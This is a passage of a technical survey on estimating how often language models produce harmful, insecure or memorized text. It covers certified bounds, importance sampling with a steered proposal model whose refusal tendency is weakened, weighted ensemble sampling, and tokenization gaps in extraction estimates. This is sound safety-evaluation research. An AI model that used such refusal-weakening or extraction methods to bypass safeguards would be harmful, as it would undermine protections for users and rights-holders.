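At these settings BEAVER can show that violations are common, but not that they are extremely rare. The upper bound on violations includes the dropped probability M, which averaged 0.018 on toxicity and 0.024 on insecure code, so the bound is far above one in a billion regardless of the oracle's output. The results also apply only to sampling at temperature 1 and to responses of at most 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks.

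### Lower bounds from a partial tree

Nazeri and colleagues explore the same kind of tree but look only for harmful responses. No response is counted twice, so for any set F of harmful leaves that the search has found,

$$\sum_{v \in F} p(v) \le p_{\text{harm}}$$

To find such leaves quickly, they average the model's internal activations separately over examples of harmful and harmless responses. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm, and the search favours tokens that move the activations that way. If the direction is wrong, the bound is only weaker, because the sum uses the original model's probabilities. The bound is also only weaker if the search misses non-canonical responses.

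Wadhwa and colleagues implemented this method themselves and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, with about the same budget. The next table shows how many prompts each method certified as risky.

| Task and model | BEAVER | Partial tree |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, Qwen3-4B | 19 | 12 |
| Insecure code, Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 13 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 8 | 6 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 47 | 20 |

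The partial tree can never be used to certify a prompt as safe, because it gives no upper bound on harm. This does not weaken its lower bounds.

Nazeri and colleagues suggest a list of banned tokens as one option for the oracle. Such a list misses a word's other tokenizations, so a lower bound for the token [cab] still holds for the word "cab", but an upper bound would not.

Even the lower bound can fail if the list contains only part of a word. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model writes "catatonic" and lists only its first token, [cat]. The oracle then also flags other words that begin with this token, so the flagged responses may be more probable than "catatonic", and a lower bound on their probability may not hold for "catatonic" itself. An oracle that searches the decoded text for "catatonic" avoids this problem.

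### Importance sampling with an unsafe model

For rare harms, a bound may be unobtainable but an estimate may still be useful. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful response by importance sampling, which means drawing from a different distribution and correcting for the difference. They sample from a proposal model q that is more willing to give harmful answers than the target model p. Each harmful response counts in proportion to how much more or less probable it is under the target:

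$$\hat{p}_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(v_i)}{q(v_i)}\, h(v_i)$$

Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. If the target gives a response a probability of 0.00001 and the proposal gives it 0.01, its weight is 0.001. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every harmful response that the target can. If the proposal generates only canonical sequences, the estimate misses the target's harmful non-canonical sequences, however many samples the researcher draws.

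To build the proposal, Angell and colleagues alter the target's internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse. They may also mix the altered model's predictions with the target's at each token, or switch back to the target after a certain number of tokens. Both adjustments keep the proposal close to the target, so a few huge weights don't dominate the estimate. Across their tests, the method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

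Their harm judges read the response, and the formula includes every tokenization that the proposal draws. They compared the estimates with 10,000 direct samples per request, which can check probabilities down to about one in 10,000. Some published estimates are much smaller, such as 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4. A reworded version of the same request had an estimate of 0.0015. The smaller estimate may be right, or the proposal may have rarely drawn the harmful responses that contribute most to the probability of harm under the target. Drawing 10,000 direct samples is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

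Angell and colleagues also describe an earlier forecasting method by Jones and colleagues, which used the probability of one handwritten harmful response as a proxy for the probability of harm. This omits other tokenizations of that response and all other harmful responses. The other responses likely account for much more of the missing probability.

### How re-encoding stored responses distorts the weights

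Importance sampling needs the exact tokens sampled from the proposal. A common way to lose them is to save the responses as text and encode them again before computing the weights. The tokenizer then returns the canonical sequence, even if the sampled sequence was different.

The table below shows the effect in the "cab" example. The target probabilities come from the earlier calculation, in which the string probability was 0.001062. The proposal probabilities are invented and add up to 0.20. The last three columns give the weight under correct scoring, when the program re-encodes the response for both models, and when it re-encodes the response only for the target and keeps the proposal's probability from sampling.

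| Tokenization | Target | Proposal | Correct | Both re-encoded | Target re-encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [cab] | 0.001000 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| [ca, b] | 0.000020 | 0.02 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |
| [c, ab] | 0.000040 | 0.06 | 0.0007 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| [c, a, b] | 0.000002 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |
| Average estimate | | | 0.001062 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 |

The average estimate is the sum, over all tokenizations, of each tokenization's weight times the proposal's probability of drawing it. Correct scoring gives the true string probability. Re-encoding for both models gives nearly twice that value, and re-encoding only for the target gives nearly four times.

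The size of the first error depends on the canonical share, the fraction of a text's probability that its canonical tokenization holds. Write s_p(x) for the share under the target and s_q(x) for the share under the proposal. When the program re-encodes for both models, the average contribution of a text x becomes

$$P(x) \cdot \frac{s_p(x)}{s_q(x)}$$

In the example, the shares are about 94 percent and 50 percent, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.88. If the target had the lower share, the estimate would be too low. If the shares were equal, the error would cancel, even if both models often produced non-canonical text. Steering changes the model's predictions, so there is no reason to assume that the shares are equal.

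The second error, re-encoding only for the target, is more serious. It makes the average contribution of x equal to the canonical score times the number of tokenizations that the proposal can produce, which is enormous for a long text. A real sample will never include most of these tokenizations, so the error would probably look like instability. Most runs would give plausible estimates, but an occasional run would give a much higher one because its sample contains a sequence to which the proposal gave a tiny probability.

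Re-encoding a response can misplace the switch between models even before the weights are computed. If the proposal switches from the steered model back to the target after 20 tokens, and the canonical encoding uses fewer tokens for the text of those first 20, its twentieth token ends later in the response. The program would then apply the steered model's probabilities to text that the target generated.

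The best safeguard is to store the token numbers along with the text. A researcher can then run the round-trip test on each harmful sample, together with its prompt, and see which weights re-encoding would change. Files that contain only text are also easy to check if the sampling program recorded the proposal's probability for each response. The researcher can score the re-encoded response with the same proposal and settings and compare the result with the recorded value. Small numerical differences are normal, but a large one suggests that the tokens have changed.

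Another check is to average the weights of all the samples, including the harmless ones. If the scoring is correct and the proposal covers everything the target can produce, the average is 1 in expectation. An average far from 1 points to a mistake or a poor proposal, though with long responses the average may be too noisy to help. When harm is common enough, comparing the estimate with one from direct sampling can also reveal a large error. Angell and colleagues found that the two agreed, which is evidence against a large error on the requests they could check but does not rule out a difference of a few percent.

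If only the text was saved, the estimate is still recoverable. The correct weight for a text is P(x)/Q(x), the ratio of its string probabilities under the target and the proposal. Calculating this ratio requires summing the probabilities of all the text's tokenizations under both models, which takes much more computation than saving the original tokens.

### Weighted Ensemble

Another approach avoids these weights by sampling only from the original model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start with N empty responses, each with a weight of 1/N. The model extends all of them to a checkpoint. The program then uses the harm score or the model's internal activations to group the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in harm.

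The program then copies some responses and drops others so that each group has about the same number. Suppose that 98 of 100 partial responses look harmless and two look dangerous, each with a weight of 0.01. After this step there are 50 of each kind, but the harmless ones still have a total weight of 0.98 and the dangerous ones 0.02. The model continues all 100, and the process repeats at the next checkpoint. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses at the end. It is correct on average no matter how the program forms the groups, but bad groups make it noisier.

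The weights come from copying and dropping partial responses, so the method doesn't need to compute the probability of a finished response. If the harm score depends only on decoded text, the estimate includes every tokenization of that text. Checkpoints could still introduce errors if the program saves partial responses as text and re-encodes them before continuing, because the model may then receive different tokens and assign different probabilities to what follows.

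In one test, a small model wrote stories and a classifier scored them for toxicity. Direct sampling of 1,048,576 stories gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version of Weighted Ensemble averaged 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs, and the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues averaged 1.67 × 10⁻⁵. The reference is itself uncertain because it corresponds to only 13 toxic stories, which gives a 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval from about 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. The reported spread between runs was 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ for Weighted Ensemble and 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ for importance sampling, both larger than the averages, so a single run of either method could be badly wrong.

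Liu and colleagues also tested widening the definition of harm after sampling, by lowering the toxicity threshold and reusing the old samples. At the lowest threshold, importance sampling underestimated the probability by 58 percent, while the versions of Weighted Ensemble were off by between 1 and 14 percent. This result is relevant if a researcher discovers that an oracle checked for a banned token and wants to replace it with one that checks for the word, because a proposal built for the narrower event may rarely produce the additional cases.

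### Estimates for a single target token

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies a much narrower event, in which one chosen token gets the model's highest next-token score on a random input. The model always outputs the highest-scoring token, so all the randomness is in the input. The probabilities range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵.

Their method represents each input by the model's activations just before it scores the next token. It raises a threshold for the target token's score in stages, keeps the activations that pass each stage and generates new ones near them. The estimate is the product of the pass rates, so five stages that each pass one activation in ten would give 10⁻⁵. The method relies on a fitted model of typical activations, so any error in that fit carries over to the estimate.

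The result applies to a single token. If the target is [cab], the event excludes inputs after which the model would write "cab" as [c, ab], because the highest-scoring next token is then [c]. It also excludes anything that depends on several tokens, such as a sentence or an explanation. Parulekar and Liu use the task to compare estimators on small models with one, two or four layers. It suits that purpose, but their estimates can't substitute for an estimate of the probability of a harmful text.

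Neither their method nor an older one that tends to overestimate gives a sound bound. They also found that their method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the older one could do better when underestimates carried a much larger penalty, as they might in a safety audit.

### Extraction probabilities for memorized text

Research on memorization asks how likely a model is to reproduce a passage from its training data. The older test gives the model the start of a passage, lets it choose the most probable token at every step, and checks whether the result matches the original. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replace this yes-or-no result with a probability. If z is a training sequence with a prefix of a tokens and a suffix of k tokens, the extraction probability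 is

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k} p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

From this they calculate how many independent attempts n someone needs to obtain the suffix at least once with probability p:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

In one example with the model Pythia 12B, the older test missed a passage with an extraction probability of 16.2 percent because one of the passage's tokens was only the second most probable. The passage would appear after about six attempts on average, and 17 attempts would give a 95 percent chance of seeing it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a law paper, also notes that tests which always take the most probable token miss large amounts of extraction.

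The formula gives the probability of one token sequence. This is normally the canonical sequence, because the suffix comes from encoded training text, so p_z leaves out every other tokenization of the passage. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 passages by sampling 1,000 continuations of each, and the results agreed. But their definition counts a match only if the tokens are the same, so a check based on it would count a non-canonical copy as a failure. The agreement therefore confirms the probability of the token sequence but does not test for a tokenization gap.

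Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the same measure to 200 books and 14 models. They took 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and scored the last 50, then moved ten characters forward and repeated this through the whole book. They counted the last 50 tokens as extracted if their joint probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token. By this measure, most models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter book and *1984*.

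The overlapping stretches do not cover alternative tokenizations. Each stretch has one sequence of tokens, which the model scores in a single run, and Cooper and colleagues do not add the probabilities of a suffix's other tokenizations. Moving the start by ten characters can change the tokens near the beginning of the prompt, but this tests a different prompt and suffix.

The omission makes their positive findings conservative, because the score is a lower bound on the string probability. Negative findings are less reliable, because a suffix can score below the threshold while its string probability is above it. For example, a suffix with a score of 0.08 percent and a canonical share of 75 percent has a string probability of about 0.107 percent, and would cross the threshold if the researchers counted all its tokenizations. Counting them could change borderline cases but probably not the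 overall results, since text that a model has not memorized usually scores far below the threshold.

The sampling settings also limit the gap here. Cooper and colleagues allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a non-canonical token contributes only if it ranks among them. Unrestricted sampling could produce a larger gap for the same passage.

When two models have different tokenizers, their scores for 50-token suffixes may refer to different passages, because 50 tokens cover different amounts of text. Models with the same tokenizer, such as the different sizes of Llama 1, do not have this problem. For others, a fair comparison would fix the suffix in characters or bytes and use its string probability.

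The direction of the error matters most when a developer uses p_z to limit access. Hayes and colleagues suggest ensuring that extraction takes more attempts than an attacker can make, for instance by limiting how often each user can query the model. Suppose p_z is one in a million. The formula gives about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of extracting the passage. If the canonical share is 80 percent, the true figure is about 555,000. A developer relying on the formula might set a limit of 600,000 attempts, which would give the attacker a better than even chance.

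## How much probability the canonical score of a given text misses

For ordinary English, the canonical tokenization usually holds almost all of a word's probability, so the canonical score of a short text is close to its string probability. But the small losses accumulate over a long text, and the score can miss a larger share of the probability for a single rare word than for a page of prose. Most of the evidence comes from three studies from 2021 to 2024, which compared the canonical scores of fixed texts with string probabilities estimated from a sample of tokenizations. The models they tested are small or old by today's standards, and the evidence for newer ones is partial.

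### Converting a reported gap into a factor

The studies report the gap in different units. A safety bound needs the factor by which the canonical score understates the string probability, which is 1 divided by the canonical share. If the gap is g bits per character and the text has n characters, then

$$\frac{P(x)}{p(\tau(x))} = 2^{gn}$$

A gap of 0.005 bits per character looks negligible, but over 1,000 characters it comes to 5 bits, or a factor of 32.

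Some papers give the gap as a percentage of the log-likelihood. For a canonical score of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 1000 bits, a gap of 0.5 percent is 5 bits. Others report perplexity per word with and without the extra tokenizations. The ratio of the two perplexities, raised to the power of the number of words, is then the factor by which the total probability exceeds the canonical score.

The usual metric for comparing models with different tokenizers is now bits per byte, which is the loss on a single tokenization of the text divided by the number of bytes (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026). A published figure is therefore a rescaled canonical score, and nobody can work out from it how much probability that score misses. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, the same paper, also shows that the metric favours some tokenizers even when the models are untrained. In that case, two tokenizers of 200,000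 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text. If one model gives a harmful text a lower canonical score than another, part of the difference may come from the tokenizers.

### The gap on different kinds of text

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, trained an English and a German model on news articles published up to September 2017. They scored 200 to 500 documents from each of several sources, using 128 tokenizations per document. The table shows the perplexity per word from the canonical tokenization and the lowest perplexity that any of their estimates gave for the text as a whole. The last column converts the difference into a probability factor for a 200-word text.

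| Test documents | Canonical | All tokenizations | Factor over 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news, same source as training | 22.62 | 22.56 | 1.7 |
| English news, other sources | 37.09 | 36.88 | 3.1 |
| English Wikipedia | 60.22 | 59.71 | 5.5 |
| English scientific abstracts | 179.20 | 175.87 | 43 |
| German news, same source as training | 37.16 | 37.08 | 1.5 |
| German Wikipedia | 66.08 | 65.63 | 3.9 |
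| German web pages | 194.02 | 192.21 | 6.5 |

Adding up multiple tokenizations of each text lowered perplexity by 0.2 to 0.3 percent on news like the training data, which is negligible for comparing models. Perplexity fell by 0.9 percent on German web pages and 1.9 percent on English scientific abstracts, the texts least like the training data. Even a 0.2 percent drop is noticeable in a probability bound, because it makes the probability of a 200-word text about one and a half times its canonical score. The true increases in probability may be larger, since most of these estimates include a limited number of tokenizations.

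Cao and Rimell used a tokenizer that assigns its own probabilities to alternative splits, whereas most current models use BPE. Chirkova and colleagues therefore tested two models with BPE tokenizers in 2023: GPT-2, in a version with about 125 million parameters, and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion. They scored up to 100 sequences of 800 tokens from each dataset and sampled 30 tokenizations of each sequence. These are some of their results, with the factors they imply for texts of two lengths:

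| Text and model | Gap, bits per character | Gap, percent of log-likelihood | Factor, 200 characters | Factor, 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, BLOOM | 0.0008 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| White House speeches, BLOOM | 0.0020 | 0.23 | 1.3 | 4 |
| English news, GPT-2 | 0.0028 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Python code, BLOOM | 0.0029 | 0.56 | 1.5 | 7 |
| English Wikipedia, GPT-2 | 0.0050 | 0.45 | 2 | 32 |
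| C++ code, BLOOM | 0.0059 | 0.98 | 2.3 | 60 |
| Urdu, BLOOM | 0.0088 | 1.00 | 3.4 | 450 |
| Basque, BLOOM | 0.0163 | 1.31 | 10 | 81,000 |
| White House speeches, GPT-2 | 0.0204 | 1.99 | 17 | 1.4 million |
| Twitter posts, GPT-2 | 0.0307 | 1.56 | 70 | 1.7 billion |

Chirkova and colleagues concluded that the gap is usually below 0.5 percent and that ignoring it does little harm to ordinary evaluations. The last two columns show why the gap still matters for probability bounds. A gap of 1.56 percent barely changes a comparison between models, but over 200 characters it amounts to a factor of 70 in probability.

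The percentages in the two studies measure different things. The 1.9 percent that Cao and Rimell found for scientific abstracts is a change in perplexity, which corresponds to a change of about 0.36 percent in log-likelihood. The largest gap that Chirkova and colleagues found, 1.99 percent, is therefore more than five times as large relative to the log-likelihood.

The gap also depends on the model. On the same speeches, it was ten times larger for GPT-2 than for BLOOM, so a developer can't apply one model's figure to another. The factors in the table are geometric means, because they are derived from average numbers of bits, and Chirkova and colleagues found that individual sequences varied widely in the datasets with large gaps. None of the datasets consisted of harmful text.

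### How rare words lose most of their probability

Most words contribute almost nothing to the gap. Chirkova and colleagues split Wikipedia text into blocks, which are roughly words, and sampled a tokenization for each in proportion to GPT-2's scores. This gave an approximate canonical share for every word in its context:

| Approximate canonical share | Percentage of words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
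| Above 0.999 | 90 | larger, amphibians, resemble |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 6.1 | crocodiles, sailed, precursors |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 2.2 | warships, redemption, Metoposaurus |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.7 | ironclad, paedomorphic, Urabi |
| Below 0.5 | 0.7 | semiaquatic, brevirostrine, temnospondyls |

At six characters per word, including the space, the Wikipedia gap of 0.005 bits per character is roughly 0.03 bits per word. Even if every word in the first four rows had the lowest share its row allows, those words would account for only about 0.0125 bits. The remaining words, fewer than one in a hundred, would then account for more than half of the gap.

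Chirkova and colleagues attribute this to the training data. A tokenizer encodes a frequent word as one or two tokens, and that sequence appears many times in the data. It encodes a rare word as a longer sequence that appears seldom or never, so other tokenizations of the word can receive a larger share of the probability. On Twitter posts, their sampler produced a non-canonical tokenization for 2.2 percent of frequent words and 7.5 percent of rare ones.

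They also added up the probabilities of every tokenization of several short phrases, which gives exact results. The reported gaps correspond to canonical shares of about 99.99 percent for "It's Friday today", about 70 percent for "Did organgatuangs fly", and about 55 percent for "runspiration from quotes", whose first word is made up. An unusual appearance alone does not produce a large gap, since the share for "throughput of 600Mbit/s" is about 99.7 percent.

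The most extreme published cases come from Geh and colleagues, who tested Gemma-2B, Llama 2 7B and Mamba-130M in 2024. For answers to multiple-choice science questions, their estimates of the string probability were close to the canonical scores. They also found individual strings for which the canonical score was far too low. The next table combines their results with examples from their poster, *Where is the signal in [token,iza,tion] space?*

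| String | Canonical share | Most probable tokenization | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.996 | [Tok, ens] (canonical) | 1.004 |
| tongueless | 0.474 | [tongue, less] | 2.1 |
| ーラク (Japanese) | 0.402 | [ーラ, ク] | 2.5 |
| HEADER_DELIMITER | 0.010 | [(space), HEADER, _, DELIM, ITER] | 100 |
| Hypnopaturist | 0.0004 | [Hyp, no, patu, rist] | 2,500 |

The poster does not label the canonical sequence for the Japanese and code strings, but its layout suggests that these shares are correct. The canonical tokenization of "tongueless" is [tong, uel, ess], which splits both "tongue" and "less", and the model gives slightly more probability to the split between them. For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical tokenization is [Hyp, nop, atu, rist], but the sequence in the table has 99.5 percent of the probability. A canonical score would understate this word's probability by a factor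 of 2,500, or more than 11 bits.

Geh and colleagues chose these strings to show that exceptions exist, and their poster presents several of them as examples of non-canonical text that models had generated. The strings are not a random sample of rare words, so a developer can't use them to estimate how common such shares are.

Cao and Rimell tested whether one can predict the gap from the tokenizer alone. The tokenizer's uncertainty about how to split a document correlated with the gap, at 0.57 for English and 0.49 for German. Documents with high uncertainty tended to have large gaps, but some documents with low uncertainty also had large gaps.

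### Why repeated words do not multiply the gap

If a rare word with a canonical share of one half appears five times, it probably contributes a factor closer to 2 than to 32, because a model tends to repeat whichever tokenization it used first. The factor would be 2⁵, or 32, if the model chose the tokenization independently each time.

Cao and Rimell compared a model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) on words when they first appeared and when they were repeated. On news from the same source as the training data, the average loss was 4.19 at a word's first appearance, 2.59 when it was repeated with the same tokens, and 16.69 when it was repeated with different tokens. If these are natural logarithms, as elsewhere in their paper, repeating the same tokens was on average more than a million times as probable as switching to different ones. Part of this difference arises because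 many of the sampled alternative tokenizations were improbable to begin with.

A more recent study, *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. In it, an OpenAI model translated long texts into German. Once the model had written a word in non-canonical tokens, it typically used the same tokens for that word again.

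Most of the sum for a text that repeats a rare word therefore comes from a few tokenizations, each using one plausible split of the word throughout. Cao and Rimell similarly found that only about five of the 128 tokenizations they scored for each scientific abstract contributed significantly to the sum. An average from long documents already includes this effect, so a short text in which every rare word is new could have a larger gap per character than a long text of the same kind.

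### Evidence from newer models

In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 and several sizes of Google's Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. They observed that the canonical tokenization holds most of the string probability. Much of the rest belongs to sequences that differ from it by a single split, such as one token divided into two. Their results cover question answering, translation and the accuracy of estimates, and they did not set out to measure how much probability the canonical tokenization misses.

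They found reason to suspect that some earlier estimates are too low. They added up the probabilities of distinct non-canonical tokenizations, which gives a proven lower bound on the non-canonical part, and compared this bound with estimates from an importance-sampling method like the one Geh and colleagues used. The estimates fell below the bound in 52 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the model and task. An underestimate hardly matters for a text with a canonical share of 99 percent, because doubling the missing 1 percent changes the total by only 1 percent, but it matters more for texts with a low canonical share.

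Researchers often can't see token probabilities for commercial models, but they can check whether a model tokenizes the same text in different ways by comparing repeated outputs. Chatzi and colleagues gave models the same prompt 100 times and looked for identical texts with different token counts, which providers disclose because they charge by the token. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the same German sentence in 26 tokens and in 28. They found such cases in every model family they tested except Gemini. One OpenAI model produced identical texts with different token counts for at least 7 percent of the prompts in Turkish and Swahili.

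This kind of test puts a ceiling on the canonical share. Let s be the canonical share of a text, and let d be the probability that two independent outputs of that text differ in token count. Both outputs are canonical with probability s², and in that case their token counts agree, so

$$d \le 1 - s^2, \qquad s \le \sqrt{1-d}$$

For example, if pairs of outputs with identical text differ in token count 10 percent of the time, the canonical share is at most about 95 percent. The method only works for texts that a model produces repeatedly, so it can't measure the canonical share for a text with a probability of one in a billion.

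*Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda posted online in 2026, lists as an open question whether models assign significant probability to non-canonical sequences. It also suggests that some findings from small models may not hold for the largest ones. There is no good basis for guessing whether larger models give these sequences more or less probability. A larger model may have seen a rare word often enough to favour its canonical tokens, or it may have learned more about how words divide and so give more probability to sensible alternatives.

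### What the averages imply for a probability bound

Suppose a developer computes a canonical score of 10⁻¹¹ for a text and wants to claim that its probability is below one in a billion. The claim is true only if the text's probability is less than 100 times its canonical score. It would be true at a factor of 70, the average for 200 characters of Twitter posts under GPT-2. It would be false for a text with the same canonical share as "Hypnopaturist", because the text's probability would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

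For most long texts, the gap cannot change whether such a claim holds. One in a billion is about 30 bits, and GPT-2 averages about 1.1 bits per character on Wikipedia text, so an average passage of 27 characters is that rare. A passage of 1,000 characters has a canonical score of around 10⁻³³³, and multiplying that by 32 still leaves it far below one in a billion. The gap matters when the canonical score is near the threshold, which happens with short strings and with long ones that are highly predictable to the model because it has memorized them or been prompted to produce them.

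The published averages are hard to apply to predictable text. Suppose a text of 1,000 characters has a canonical score of one in a billion. If the gap is 0.005 bits per character, the string probability is 32 times higher than that score. The same study also reports the gap for the same data as 0.45 percent of the log-likelihood, which here would be only 0.13 bits and would make the string probability about 10 percent higher. The smaller estimate is probably more accurate for memorized text, because when a word's canonical tokens have a probability of 0.98, all its other tokenizations can have at most 0.02 combined. But no study has measured the gap separately for predictable text, and a single rare word could produce a larger gap than either estimate.

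A claim about a set of harmful texts depends on a weighted average of their canonical shares. If S is the set and s(x) is the canonical share of a text x, then

$$\frac{\sum_{x \in S} p(\tau(x))}{\sum_{x \in S} P(x)} = \frac{\sum_{x \in S} P(x)\, s(x)}{\sum_{x \in S} P(x)}$$

The right-hand side is the average share, with each text weighted by its string probability. One text with a share of 0.0004 has little effect on the average if it makes up a small part of the total probability. But if every text in the set must contain the same rare word, such as the name of a particular compound, that word's low share lowers the share of every text, and the canonical total for the whole set may be too low by a similar factor.

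### Which harmful texts may have the largest gaps

The results for harmless text suggest which harmful texts are worth calculating directly. None of the three studies tested harmful texts, so what follows is inference.

The canonical score is likely to miss more probability on rare personal names and chemical names. The tokenizer splits both into several pieces, and the many short parts of a systematic chemical name can be divided in more than one plausible way. The Wikipedia words for which the canonical tokenization had the lowest share of the probability were mostly scientific terms and foreign names. A prompt that already contains the name probably reduces the gap, since the model can copy the canonical tokens from it.

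The average gap for code was moderate, at 0.56 percent for Python and 0.98 percent for C++. A large gap is more of a risk for individual identifiers like HEADER_DELIMITER, especially where a space can be either a separate token or part of the next one. For passwords and access keys, the gap could be large or small. A random key has no natural boundaries, so a model that generates one character by character or in small pieces can produce the same string through many different token sequences. But if the model memorized a key from its training data, it saw the key in canonical tokens and would probably reproduce it that way.

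Text in languages with little training data may also be at risk, judging by the results for Basque and Urdu. The risk should be smaller for languages whose text the tokenizer already splits almost into single characters, as Qwen3's does with Bengali and Tamil.

No published work appears to compare canonical scores with string probabilities for harmful text. The closest work concerns memorized passages, which can raise privacy and copyright problems. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of many outputs that differ from a passage by a few token edits. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a probability of 0.143 of producing the exact tokens. The probability of producing either those tokens or one of two slightly different versions was at least 0.358.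 For some other passages, the exact tokens had a probability of zero under the sampling settings, while the near-verbatim total was above 0.85.

Most of the additional probability may come from small changes in wording, so these differences don't measure the tokenization gap. But some of it could come from the same words in different tokens, because splitting one token into two counts as only a few edits and can stay within the permitted distance. The search returns each sequence with its exact probability, so a researcher could decode the results and add up the probabilities of the noncanonical sequences that spell the original passage. The sum would be a lower bound on how much the canonical score misses for text that a developer has reason to worry about.

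## How often models produce non-canonical output

A researcher can sample from a model and run the round-trip test on each output, rather than start with a text and measure the canonical tokenization's share of its probability. The rate of non-canonical output varies widely. In one study, more than half of all complete samples generated without a prompt were non-canonical for five of the six models. For short answers to English questions, the rate can be below 1 in 200.

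### Samples without a prompt

Geh and colleagues sampled text without a prompt and found that longer samples were less often canonical. Most of the non-canonical samples were not in English. Many were code or text in languages that use characters outside the English alphabet, but some were grammatical English.

Vieira and colleagues provide figures for the canonicality rate, Z, which is the probability that a whole sampled sequence is canonical. Suppose a program discards every non-canonical sample. The probability of each canonical sequence v then rises from p(v) to p(v)/Z, and its log-loss, the negative logarithm of its probability, falls by the same amount for every text:

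$$-\log_2 p(v) - \left(-\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{Z}\right) = -\log_2 Z$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average loss on passages from Wikipedia falls from 248.2 to 246.8 bits. The gain is 1.4 bits, so Z is 2⁻¹·⁴, or about 0.38, and 62 percent of complete samples contain at least one non-canonical stretch. The same calculation gives these values for the other models:

| Model | Gain in log-loss, bits | Canonicality rate Z |
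|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.9 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.9 to 2.0 | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.54 to 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 0.38 |

The published losses have one decimal place, so each rate may be off by a few hundredths. Larger models do not consistently have higher rates.

The researchers estimated Z from weighted samples instead of counting how many samples were canonical. They drew 2,000 samples from each model while blocking every token that would have made the sequence non-canonical, and recorded how much probability remained at each step. A sample's weight is the product of these amounts, and the average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z. For example, if the blocked tokens held 0.5 percent of the probability at each of 100 steps, the weight would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61.

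Output length affects these estimates too. For the Llama models, they levelled off after 256 tokens, probably because most samples had ended by then. GPT-2 tends to produce longer outputs, and its canonicality rate was still falling at 1,024 tokens, where the researchers cut the samples off. The rates for GPT-2's complete outputs are therefore likely to be much lower than those in the table.

The estimates also depend on a fast test that checks only pairs of neighbouring tokens. The test ignores the pre-tokenizer, apart from a list of exceptions the researchers compiled, so it misclassifies some pairs, such as two line breaks in a row. Accepting a non-canonical pair raises the estimate of Z, and rejecting a canonical one lowers it. Nobody has reported the size of the net error.

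### Responses to prompts in different languages

Chatzi and colleagues studied a more typical use, in which a model responds to a prompt. They tested three GPT models, one Gemini model, one Claude model and two open models. Most were small, and all have since been superseded. The models translated, spell-checked or rephrased short Wikipedia texts. For each task and language, each model answered 100 prompts, 100 times each, at a temperature of 1.

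Customers pay by the token, so the same text can cost different amounts depending on how the model tokenizes it. Among German texts that a model returned with different token counts, the version with the most tokens cost up to 15 percent more than the version with the fewest.

GPT-5 mini's figure of at least 7 percent for Turkish and Swahili is a percentage of prompts. A prompt counts if any two of its 100 responses have the same text but different token counts, so the percentage of non-canonical responses could be higher or lower. The researchers found no such pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but it still produced a few non-canonical responses, under 1 percent. The providers of both models disclose only how many tokens a response has, so the researchers could recognize a non-canonical response only if its token count differed from that of the canonical tokenization.

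A full round-trip test is possible for the two open models because their tokens are available. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of non-canonical responses for Llama 3.1 8B, then for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is for school mathematics problems.

| Language | Translation | Spell-checking | Rephrasing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 5.5 / 8.6 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 4.2 / 0.7 |
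| French | 3.5 / 8.6 | 11.8 / 18.4 | 2.2 / 3.7 | 13.0 / 0.6 |
| Portuguese | 3.9 / 10.0 | 11.9 / 16.8 | 2.2 / 3.0 | – |
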